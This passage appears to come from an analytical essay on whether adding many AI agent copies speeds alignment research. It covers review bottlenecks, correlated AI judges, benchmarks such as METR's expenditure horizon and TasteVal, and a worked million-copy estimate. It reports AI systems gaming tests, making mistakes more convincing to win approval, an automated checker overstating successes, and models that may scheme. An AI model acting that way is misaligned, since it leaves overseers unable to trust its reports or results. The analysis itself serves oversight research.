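Gusev and Bernal Neira, who work on optimisation theory at Purdue University, created a backlog of this kind in September 2026. They gave groups of AI agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and software, and an instruction to keep making correct and useful progress, but no scientific ideas. The agents ran on one machine through subscriptions that cost $800 a month.

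Within a few weeks, the agents produced material for 45 papers in optimisation and the physical sciences, including 22 complete drafts, and proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments. On the first day of one run, they wrote more notes than the two researchers could read in a week.

Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed that each of these 53 items would take three working days to check. That comes to about 160 working days, or more than seven months of full-time work for one person. This is an estimate because they haven't finished the review, and they think three days is more likely to be too short than too long. If the agents took four weeks to produce the items, keeping up with one machine would require eight full-time reviewers.

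They found no major scientific errors in the part they had checked, but the agents had already found some themselves. In one project, agents wrote a program to certify bounds on the solutions of optimisation problems, and reported success on 269 of 289 test problems. Another agent then found that the checking program had accepted invalid steps. Only 188 of the bounds passed a recheck, and a new run with the repaired program certified 203. Agents can therefore be useful reviewers, but an automatic check can approve bad work until someone examines the check itself.

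*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figures that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company at any one time in August 2026, and that Claude sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the wait, the same sessions could do up to five times as much work. Some of that input is instructions and decisions rather than review, so the 80% figure doesn't directly measure people's capacity to check results.

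People can't check the results by reading everything the copies write. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 agents, each writing 1,000 tokens per second, would write roughly 10,000 times as much as 1,000 full-time researchers could read. But reviewers don't need to read every failed attempt, or the steps of proofs that Lean has checked.

Making research easier to produce could even reduce the capacity to check it. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models a journal editor who can't see a paper's quality directly and uses its scope as a clue. As AI makes ambitious papers easier to write, weaker researchers can better imitate stronger ones, so reviewers spend more of their time on weak work. The reviewers are volunteers who offer less time when it contributes less to science. Beyond a certain point, making papers even easier to write stops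 increasing verified knowledge and can reduce it. This wouldn't happen if the editor could see quality directly.

A developer can pay its reviewers, so it may not lose them in this way. But it can no longer use a long paper with many careful-looking experiments as evidence that somebody spent months on the work, because an agent can now write one in hours.

### Why alignment is harder to check than mathematics

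Once Lean has checked a proof, people only have to confirm that the theorem is the one they meant to prove. Checking alignment research can rarely be split so cleanly between machines and people. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates empirical from conceptual research, as Carlsmith does, and adds a third kind, direct alignment work, which makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising its training. People can test the system afterwards, but how much they learn depends on how well their tests measure alignment.

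Cotton-Barratt thinks conceptual research is harder to automate than empirical research because it has no verifiable signal of progress. He counts designing tests and scores as conceptual, although researchers often do it alongside their experiments. By this classification, people had done much of the conceptual work in Anthropic's experiments before the copies started.

Carlsmith thinks empirical alignment research is about as easy to evaluate as other experimental sciences, which have a good record. He is less confident about conceptual research, because it relies almost entirely on argument, and people in other fields that do so, such as philosophy, often keep disagreeing.

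He also distinguishes checking a piece of work from checking the process that produced it. Someone who can't judge a string theory textbook may still trust it because of who wrote it. Researchers often know that a colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer, but they have less evidence of this for an AI system, which may have learned to please its reviewers or exploit their tests. They can gather some evidence by studying how the system behaves on tasks they can check and using that to predict how it will behave on the rest.

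This approach suits large numbers of copies because they share the same weights. Evidence that one copy is reliable on a certain kind of task applies to all of them, so people don't need to repeat the study for each one. But if the prediction that a copy will be reliable is wrong, it's wrong for every copy.

Alignment also requires stronger evidence than most AI research does. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that mainstream AI research focuses on average performance, while alignment researchers need to know about the worst cases. A model that behaves well 99.9% of the time still misbehaves a million times in a billion conversations. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million conversations, a developer needs about three million random tests without a failure. Extra copies can run those tests, but someone still has to judge whether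 the tests resemble situations where the model would be dangerous.

### Mistakes that reviewers approve

Bowkis and colleagues focus on work that people judge badly even with enough time. They call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people reliably know a bus when they see one. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgement is systematically wrong. In the 19th century, for example, most physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, so asking more of them to review the idea would probably not have exposed the mistake.

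Alignment depends on judgements of this kind. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause serious harm to see what it does, so they have to judge what its behaviour in safer tests implies about its behaviour elsewhere.

Training copies to win approval can hide the remaining errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 results are wrong, and reviewers can recognise the mistake in half of those. They reject those 100 and approve the other 900, of which 100 are wrong. The developer then trains its copies to produce work that reviewers approve. If this removes only the mistakes that reviewers can recognise, they approve all of the next 1,000 results, and 100 are still wrong. The rejection rate has fallen from 10% to zero, but the error rate among approved results has fallen only from 11% to 10%. If the copies instead learn to make their mistakes more convincing, reviewers may approve all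 200 wrong results.

AI systems can also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not look for it.

More research can also create false confidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose they all rely on one theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers show nothing. The probability is then about 5%, and more papers based on the same theory wouldn't get it below that, however many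 copies were writing them.

In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe may deploy it before anyone discovers the mistake.

### Can copies check one another?

The obvious way to clear a backlog is to assign some of the copies to review. Checking a result is often easier than producing it. Gusev and Bernal Neira also point out that human review is a weak standard, since reviewers miss most of the errors that experimenters plant in papers. Agents can also rerun calculations that people rarely have time to repeat.

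*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) provides some early evidence from two case studies. AI reviewers identified many of the same limitations as human experts and reliably rejected the agents' drafts, so they seemed better at judging research than the agents were at producing it. But one reviewing tool was much more lenient than the others, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Rejecting poor drafts also doesn't show that a reviewer can recognise good work.

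The value of a second AI screener depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. In the earlier example, the first screener left 90 good and 90 bad results. A second one that is equally accurate but makes independent mistakes would leave 81 good and 9 bad, so reviewers would find 18 good results a week instead of ten. If the second screener is instead another copy of the same model and passes 80% of the bad results that the first passed, 72 bad results would remain, and reviewers would find only ten or eleven good ones a week.

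Gusev and Bernal Neira cite evidence that nine AI judges can be worth about two independent ones. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, a million judges with the same correlation would be worth about 2.3. In some of their own runs, they had one company's model check work by another's. They say this reduces the overlap in errors but doesn't remove it.

They also propose that experts audit AI reviewers by checking a random sample of the results they accept, so the experts' workload doesn't grow with the number of results. If the experts check 300 and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the accepted results are wrong, whether there are 5,000 or 5 million of them. Checking 300 takes 15 weeks at 20 a week, and the experts have to repeat the audit when the model changes.

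An error rate just below 1% would be very good for many purposes, but it could still mean nearly 500 errors in 50,000 results, and one of them could be in the result that convinced the developer its model was safe. An audit also counts only the errors that experts can recognise, so it doesn't solve the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

Carlsmith suggests another way to save time: let copies continue their research without waiting for approval while people review it and step in only when they find a problem. But if people can check only 20 of every 1,000 results, chosen at random, they have a 2% chance of catching a particular faulty result in the week it appears, and other copies may already be building on it.

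### Checking the score instead of each result

A good automated scoring method can save much more human time. In Anthropic's August experiment, software scored about 1,660 proposed fixes for ten alignment failures. Reviewers checking 20 a week would have needed more than a year and a half. Once people have agreed on a scoring method, each extra copy can test its own ideas without adding to the reviewers' workload.

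Somebody still has to check that the score measures the right thing, and keep it up to date. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* notes that benchmarks need adjusting for each model, because the old tasks are too easy for more capable models. Bowkis and colleagues warn that copies may eventually design the scores as well. A flaw that people miss in a score would then affect all the research that tries to improve that score.

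Cotton-Barratt thinks developers may have plenty of automated empirical research before they can automate conceptual research well. In that case, people could add more by specifying better things to measure than by running more experiments themselves.

Scores also don't replace the final safety checks. *Automation collapse*, a post about automating AI safety, argues that if developers validate AI-written alignment methods by testing them, people will still have to do the safety assurance, much as they would for methods written by people. Suppose inventing a method takes people two years and assurance takes one. Even if copies invented it instantly, the whole process would be only three times as fast.

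Understanding a correct result takes time too. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026) cites Terence Tao's point that producing, verifying, understanding and using results can advance at very different rates. For example, mathematicians have a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis but don't yet know what new ideas it contains. In alignment, a developer that doesn't understand why a method worked has little basis for expecting it to work on the next model.

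### Is labour the bottleneck at all?

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that structural barriers hold back useful automated alignment research more than a shortage of intelligence does, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. If a lack of capability were the main constraint, alignment research would become more productive as AI became more capable and more dangerous. On that assumption, some researchers and forecasters have predicted that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

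Suppose a developer needs nine months to recruit reviewers, agree on standards of evidence and decide who can stop a release. If the developer starts when the critical period begins, a six-month period ends before the review system is ready, and a twelve-month period leaves three months to use it. Extra copies could help draft the procedures, but they can't give themselves the authority to stop a release. This is a good reason to build the review system early, though labour could still matter once the system exists.

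Alignment researcher David Africa identifies a different bottleneck. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), he predicted that AI would automate nearly all clearly specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months. He expected the hard parts to be formalization (turning a vague concern into a precise question) and judging which research directions matter. One of his examples is defining deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's goals, precisely enough that researchers can write a test for it and be confident it tests the right thing.

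Africa says that three of the five research agendas he considered still lacked the right precise questions. An AI system can suggest 20 ways to formalize a concern, but he thinks a person still has to judge which one captures it. He expected AI to make this work perhaps twice as fast, and expected no larger speedup within 18 months. If he is right, a thousand copies that each suggest 20 versions would mostly give that person 20,000 suggestions to read, and another researcher with good judgement would help far more than another thousand copies.

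Forecasts like this can become outdated quickly. Africa thought AI might take 6 to 12 months longer to automate well-specified mathematics than experimental machine learning, but eight months later a mathematician and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. That doesn't refute his main argument, because Riemann had stated the question precisely in 1859.

Africa also says he could prove too pessimistic if researchers develop new ways to check claims about alignment, such as tools that quickly turn a proposed definition into testable predictions. He thinks such methods would speed up formalization and strategic judgement more than anything else. Copies could use them to test all 20,000 suggestions and discard those whose predictions failed. A person would then have to judge only the rest.

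## What would measure alignment progress better than a headcount?

A developer could replace the headcount with a measure of how much sooner research finishes, what it costs, how well the researchers choose their experiments, or who does the work. Several organisations published measures like these in 2026, but all of them applied the measures to AI research in general. Most of that research aims to make AI more capable, so alignment researchers would have to adapt the measures.

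### Calendar speed-up

Calendar speed-up is the time a project would take without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If a fix would have taken people a year but takes four months with AI, the speed-up is threefold. This number includes the effects of duplication, waiting and checking. The time without AI is hard to estimate, because a company can't go back and do the same project without it.

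A recent attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic gave it extensive access. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

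The company used some AI in the earlier period too, so that isn't a comparison with having no AI. If AI accounts for between half and all of the increase, the pace without it would be 1 to 1.5 times the old one, and AI's own contribution would be a 1.3-fold to twofold speed-up. This fits Anthropic's August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic considered its research significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

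People also confuse gains in productivity with faster progress in calendar time. Anthropic's staff estimated that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive, and Anthropic thought it would take roughly ten times that gain to double the pace of progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this and offers a guess that making workers five times as fast would be enough. A productivity survey therefore can't replace an estimate of when the work will be finished.

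### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed measuring an agent by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people would with the same money. The agent is the better buy only for budgets below that horizon.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026. METR interviewed two of them and estimated that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of a person's work, or roughly $2,500.

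It then had six models continue from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for tokens and experiments. The horizon was $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8, $2,300 for GPT-5.5, and zero for two older models that made no real improvement. By the end of its run, Opus 4.8 had improved the record by about 1.5%, which people could have achieved for about $3,750. Much of its budget therefore produced very little improvement, which a headcount wouldn't show.

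The dollar figures are uncertain because nobody knows exactly what the human work costs. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and if they needed $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The measure also leaves out people and AI working together, and it suits problems where progress is steady and easy to verify. The contest's maintainer thought only about 60% of the speed Opus 4.8 gained was worth keeping, because some of its changes were too narrowly fitted to the contest.

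### Choosing experiments well

*TasteVal* tests how efficiently a model uses experiment compute. The model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes all the code. Each of the eight tasks has a budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip. At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

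Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At that ratio, it would need about 17 chip-hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. An average attempt cost $282, against $9,123 for an expert. This kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the models' final results has doubled only about every 15 months. How fast AI seems to be improving therefore depends heavily on the measure.

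The experiments ran one at a time, so an efficiency of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same chip. We can't assume that the same researcher would need half as many chips in a large cluster.

The tasks were also unusually clear. When Jaffe and Sherburn, who created the test, hid the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models did not have to decide which problems were worth solving. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented components in 540 of the models' final submissions, but they found none in the human submissions either.

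### The share of work that AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic calculated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" roughly means that Claude does most of the task from a broad instruction while people supervise. No category was fully autonomous,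 but Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work.

That last figure makes the jump from 1% to 26% harder to interpret. If many tasks were just below the line between collaborating and leading, a modest improvement could have moved them all across it. Claude also produced the ratings, so they may reflect its blind spots.

Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster research goes, either. Even if Claude could do that 26% without people, Tadepalli's formula with his main value of σ would limit the gain in research capacity to about 2.2-fold, however many copies ran. Counting the hours agents work has the same weakness. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that interactive agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, but that human attention limited what the agents could achieve.

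### What an alignment version would need

To measure calendar speed-up, alignment researchers would need to agree on milestones in advance. They could, for example, measure the time from discovering a fault to having a fix that still works on the next model. Capabilities researchers can use general indexes of test results, but alignment has no agreed equivalent.

The expenditure horizon would be easiest to adapt to scorable problems such as the ten alignment failures in Anthropic's August experiment. People would need the same chance as the copies to run experiments and try again, so that researchers could estimate what each further improvement costs. Anthropic could also apply its 26% method to alignment tasks alone, with separate figures for running experiments, choosing what to measure and checking results. The share of computing power spent on safety wouldn't be a good substitute because,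 as IT之家 notes, safety research usually needs less computing power.

Researchers have begun to measure judgement about safety research directly. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of research proposals, and a model has to predict which proposal in each pair experienced AI safety researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time at its highest effort. Guessing would give 50%, and human researchers agree with the answers about 77% of the time. But the answers are opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better. A stronger test would use the results of carrying out both proposals in each pair.

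For conceptual research, there may be no experiment to run. METR (2026) included a set of rated conceptual arguments in its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, alongside a version of the NanoGPT contest. Such a set can test whether a model recognises arguments that people already consider good, but not whether those people are right.

### Trammell's experiment

None of these measures shows what happens when a developer adds more copies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as NanoGPT, for the same amount of time. Researchers could then see how progress grows with group size, and at what size the extra agents mostly repeat work or get in one another's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show whether those tools raise that size.

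Historical records mix these losses with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the experiment, every group starts with the same program and the same ideas still to find. But a larger group will reach the harder ideas sooner, so its final score still mixes the two effects. Comparing how long each group takes to reach the same score separates them.

Suppose ten agents need 40 hours to make the program 1% faster, and 100 agents need 12.6 hours. Ten times as many agents finish 3.2 times as fast, which gives a parallel exponent of 0.5. The difficulty of finding ideas doesn't affect this comparison, because both groups made the same improvement. To measure that difficulty, researchers can have ten agents make the program another 1% faster. If this takes 60 hours instead of 40, the next ideas are 50% harder to find.

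Hambardzumyan and colleagues' tests on machine-learning competitions resemble this design on a small scale. Four agents sharing a pool of solutions took three hours to match the score one agent reached in 24. That implies an exponent of about 1.5, perhaps because the agents could combine one another's solutions. Between four and eight agents, the exponent was close to zero. The scores are noisy, but they suggest that a single exponent may not describe even groups of up to eight agents, let alone a million copies.

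*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, comes closer to the problem Trammell had in mind. The company ran 153 agents separately on a version of the NanoGPT contest, using 18 models. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The better models ran more careful experiments. In 24 hours, the leading Claude Fable 5 run closed 41% of the gap to the human record, compared with 16% for Claude Opus 4.8. The experiment varied the model, not the size of the group, so it doesn't give an exponent. But Prime Intellect published the full records, which others could use to count how many new ideas each additional run contributes.

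### A million copies, from start to finish

The next example estimates when a million copies would finish each of two projects. The scorable project is to make a model resist prompt injection on a set of hidden tests. The conceptual one is to define deceptive alignment precisely enough that researchers can test for it. All the inputs are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Input | Scorable | Conceptual |
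|---|---|---|
| Human team for comparison | 100 people | 10 people |
| Time the team needs for work that can be shared | 730 days | 600 days |
| Serial floor | 30 days of training runs | 90 days of thinking |
| Exchange rate | 1 copy per researcher | 100 copies per researcher |
| Copies that only repeat others' work | 90% | 90% |
| Parallel exponent for the remaining copies | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Results that people have to judge | 20 | 500 |
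| Results they can judge in a week | 20 | 20 |

For the scorable project:

1. A million copies equal a million researchers.
2. Without the 90% that repeat others' work, 100,000 remain, or 1,000 times the human team.
3. 1,000^0.7 is 126, so the shared work takes about 6 days instead of 730.
4. The training runs add 30 days.
5. Software scores every attempt and reviewers examine the best 20, which adds a week.

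The copies take 43 days to finish the project. The human team, with the same training runs and review, would need 767 days, so the copies are about 18 times as fast.

For the conceptual project:

1. A million copies equal 10,000 researchers.
2. Without the repeated work, 1,000 remain, or 100 times the human team.
3. 100^0.5 is 10, so the shared work takes 60 days instead of 600.
4. The serial thinking adds 90 days, assuming that the copies think at human speed.
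5. With no automatic score, 500 proposals go to the reviewers, who need 25 weeks, or 175 days.

The copies take 325 days to finish this project. The human team would need 697, assuming that it discards its own weak ideas and submits only 20 proposals, so the copies are only about twice as fast.

The next table changes one input at a time and gives the number of days to finish.

| Change | Scorable | Conceptual |
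|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 325 |
| A tenth as many copies | 66 | 455 |
| Ten times as many copies | 38 | 284 |
| Parallel exponent higher by 0.1 | 40 | 303 |
| Serial floor halved | 28 | 280 |
| Checking capacity doubled | 39 | 238 |

The scorable project would benefit most from shorter training runs, and the conceptual one from more reviewers. Ten times as many copies would save five days on the scorable project and 41 on the conceptual one. Eliminating all duplication, or making the exchange rate ten times as good, would save the same number of days on each.

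The exchange rate could still determine the outcome of the conceptual project in another way, because the calculation fails at step 1 if the copies can't recognise a good definition at all.

### Counting the same loss twice

Giving each problem a percentage and multiplying them all together would be simpler, but it can count the same loss twice. For example, published estimates of the parallel exponent already allow for duplicated work. If such an estimate is 0.5, a million researchers, who are 10,000 times the team of 100, would do the shared work 100 times as fast. Removing 90% of the copies first would reduce that to about 32 times by subtracting the duplication again. The example avoids this by using an exponent only for copies that do different things.

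If researchers calculate an exponent from the finishing times of whole projects, time spent waiting for training runs has already lowered it, so adding a serial floor would count that time twice. An exchange rate based on a team's results, such as those of the five copies in Anthropic's August experiment, likewise already accounts for any work the copies duplicated.

The serial floor and the review are fixed numbers of days, not percentages. In the scorable project, they take up 5% of the human team's time and 86% of the copies' time.

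### What to state beside a copy count

Anyone who quotes a copy count as a forecast of alignment progress should also give:

- The speed of each copy, and how much hardware is left for experiments.
- The task behind the exchange rate, and whether the rate matches hours, cost or results.
- The largest group of agents that anyone has tested on similar work, and what the last agents added.
- The steps that have to happen in order, and how long they take.
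- How many results people can check in a week, and how many will need checking. For example, IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, of which people review about 50.
- The expected finishing date with the copies and without them, and when the system that needs the result will arrive.
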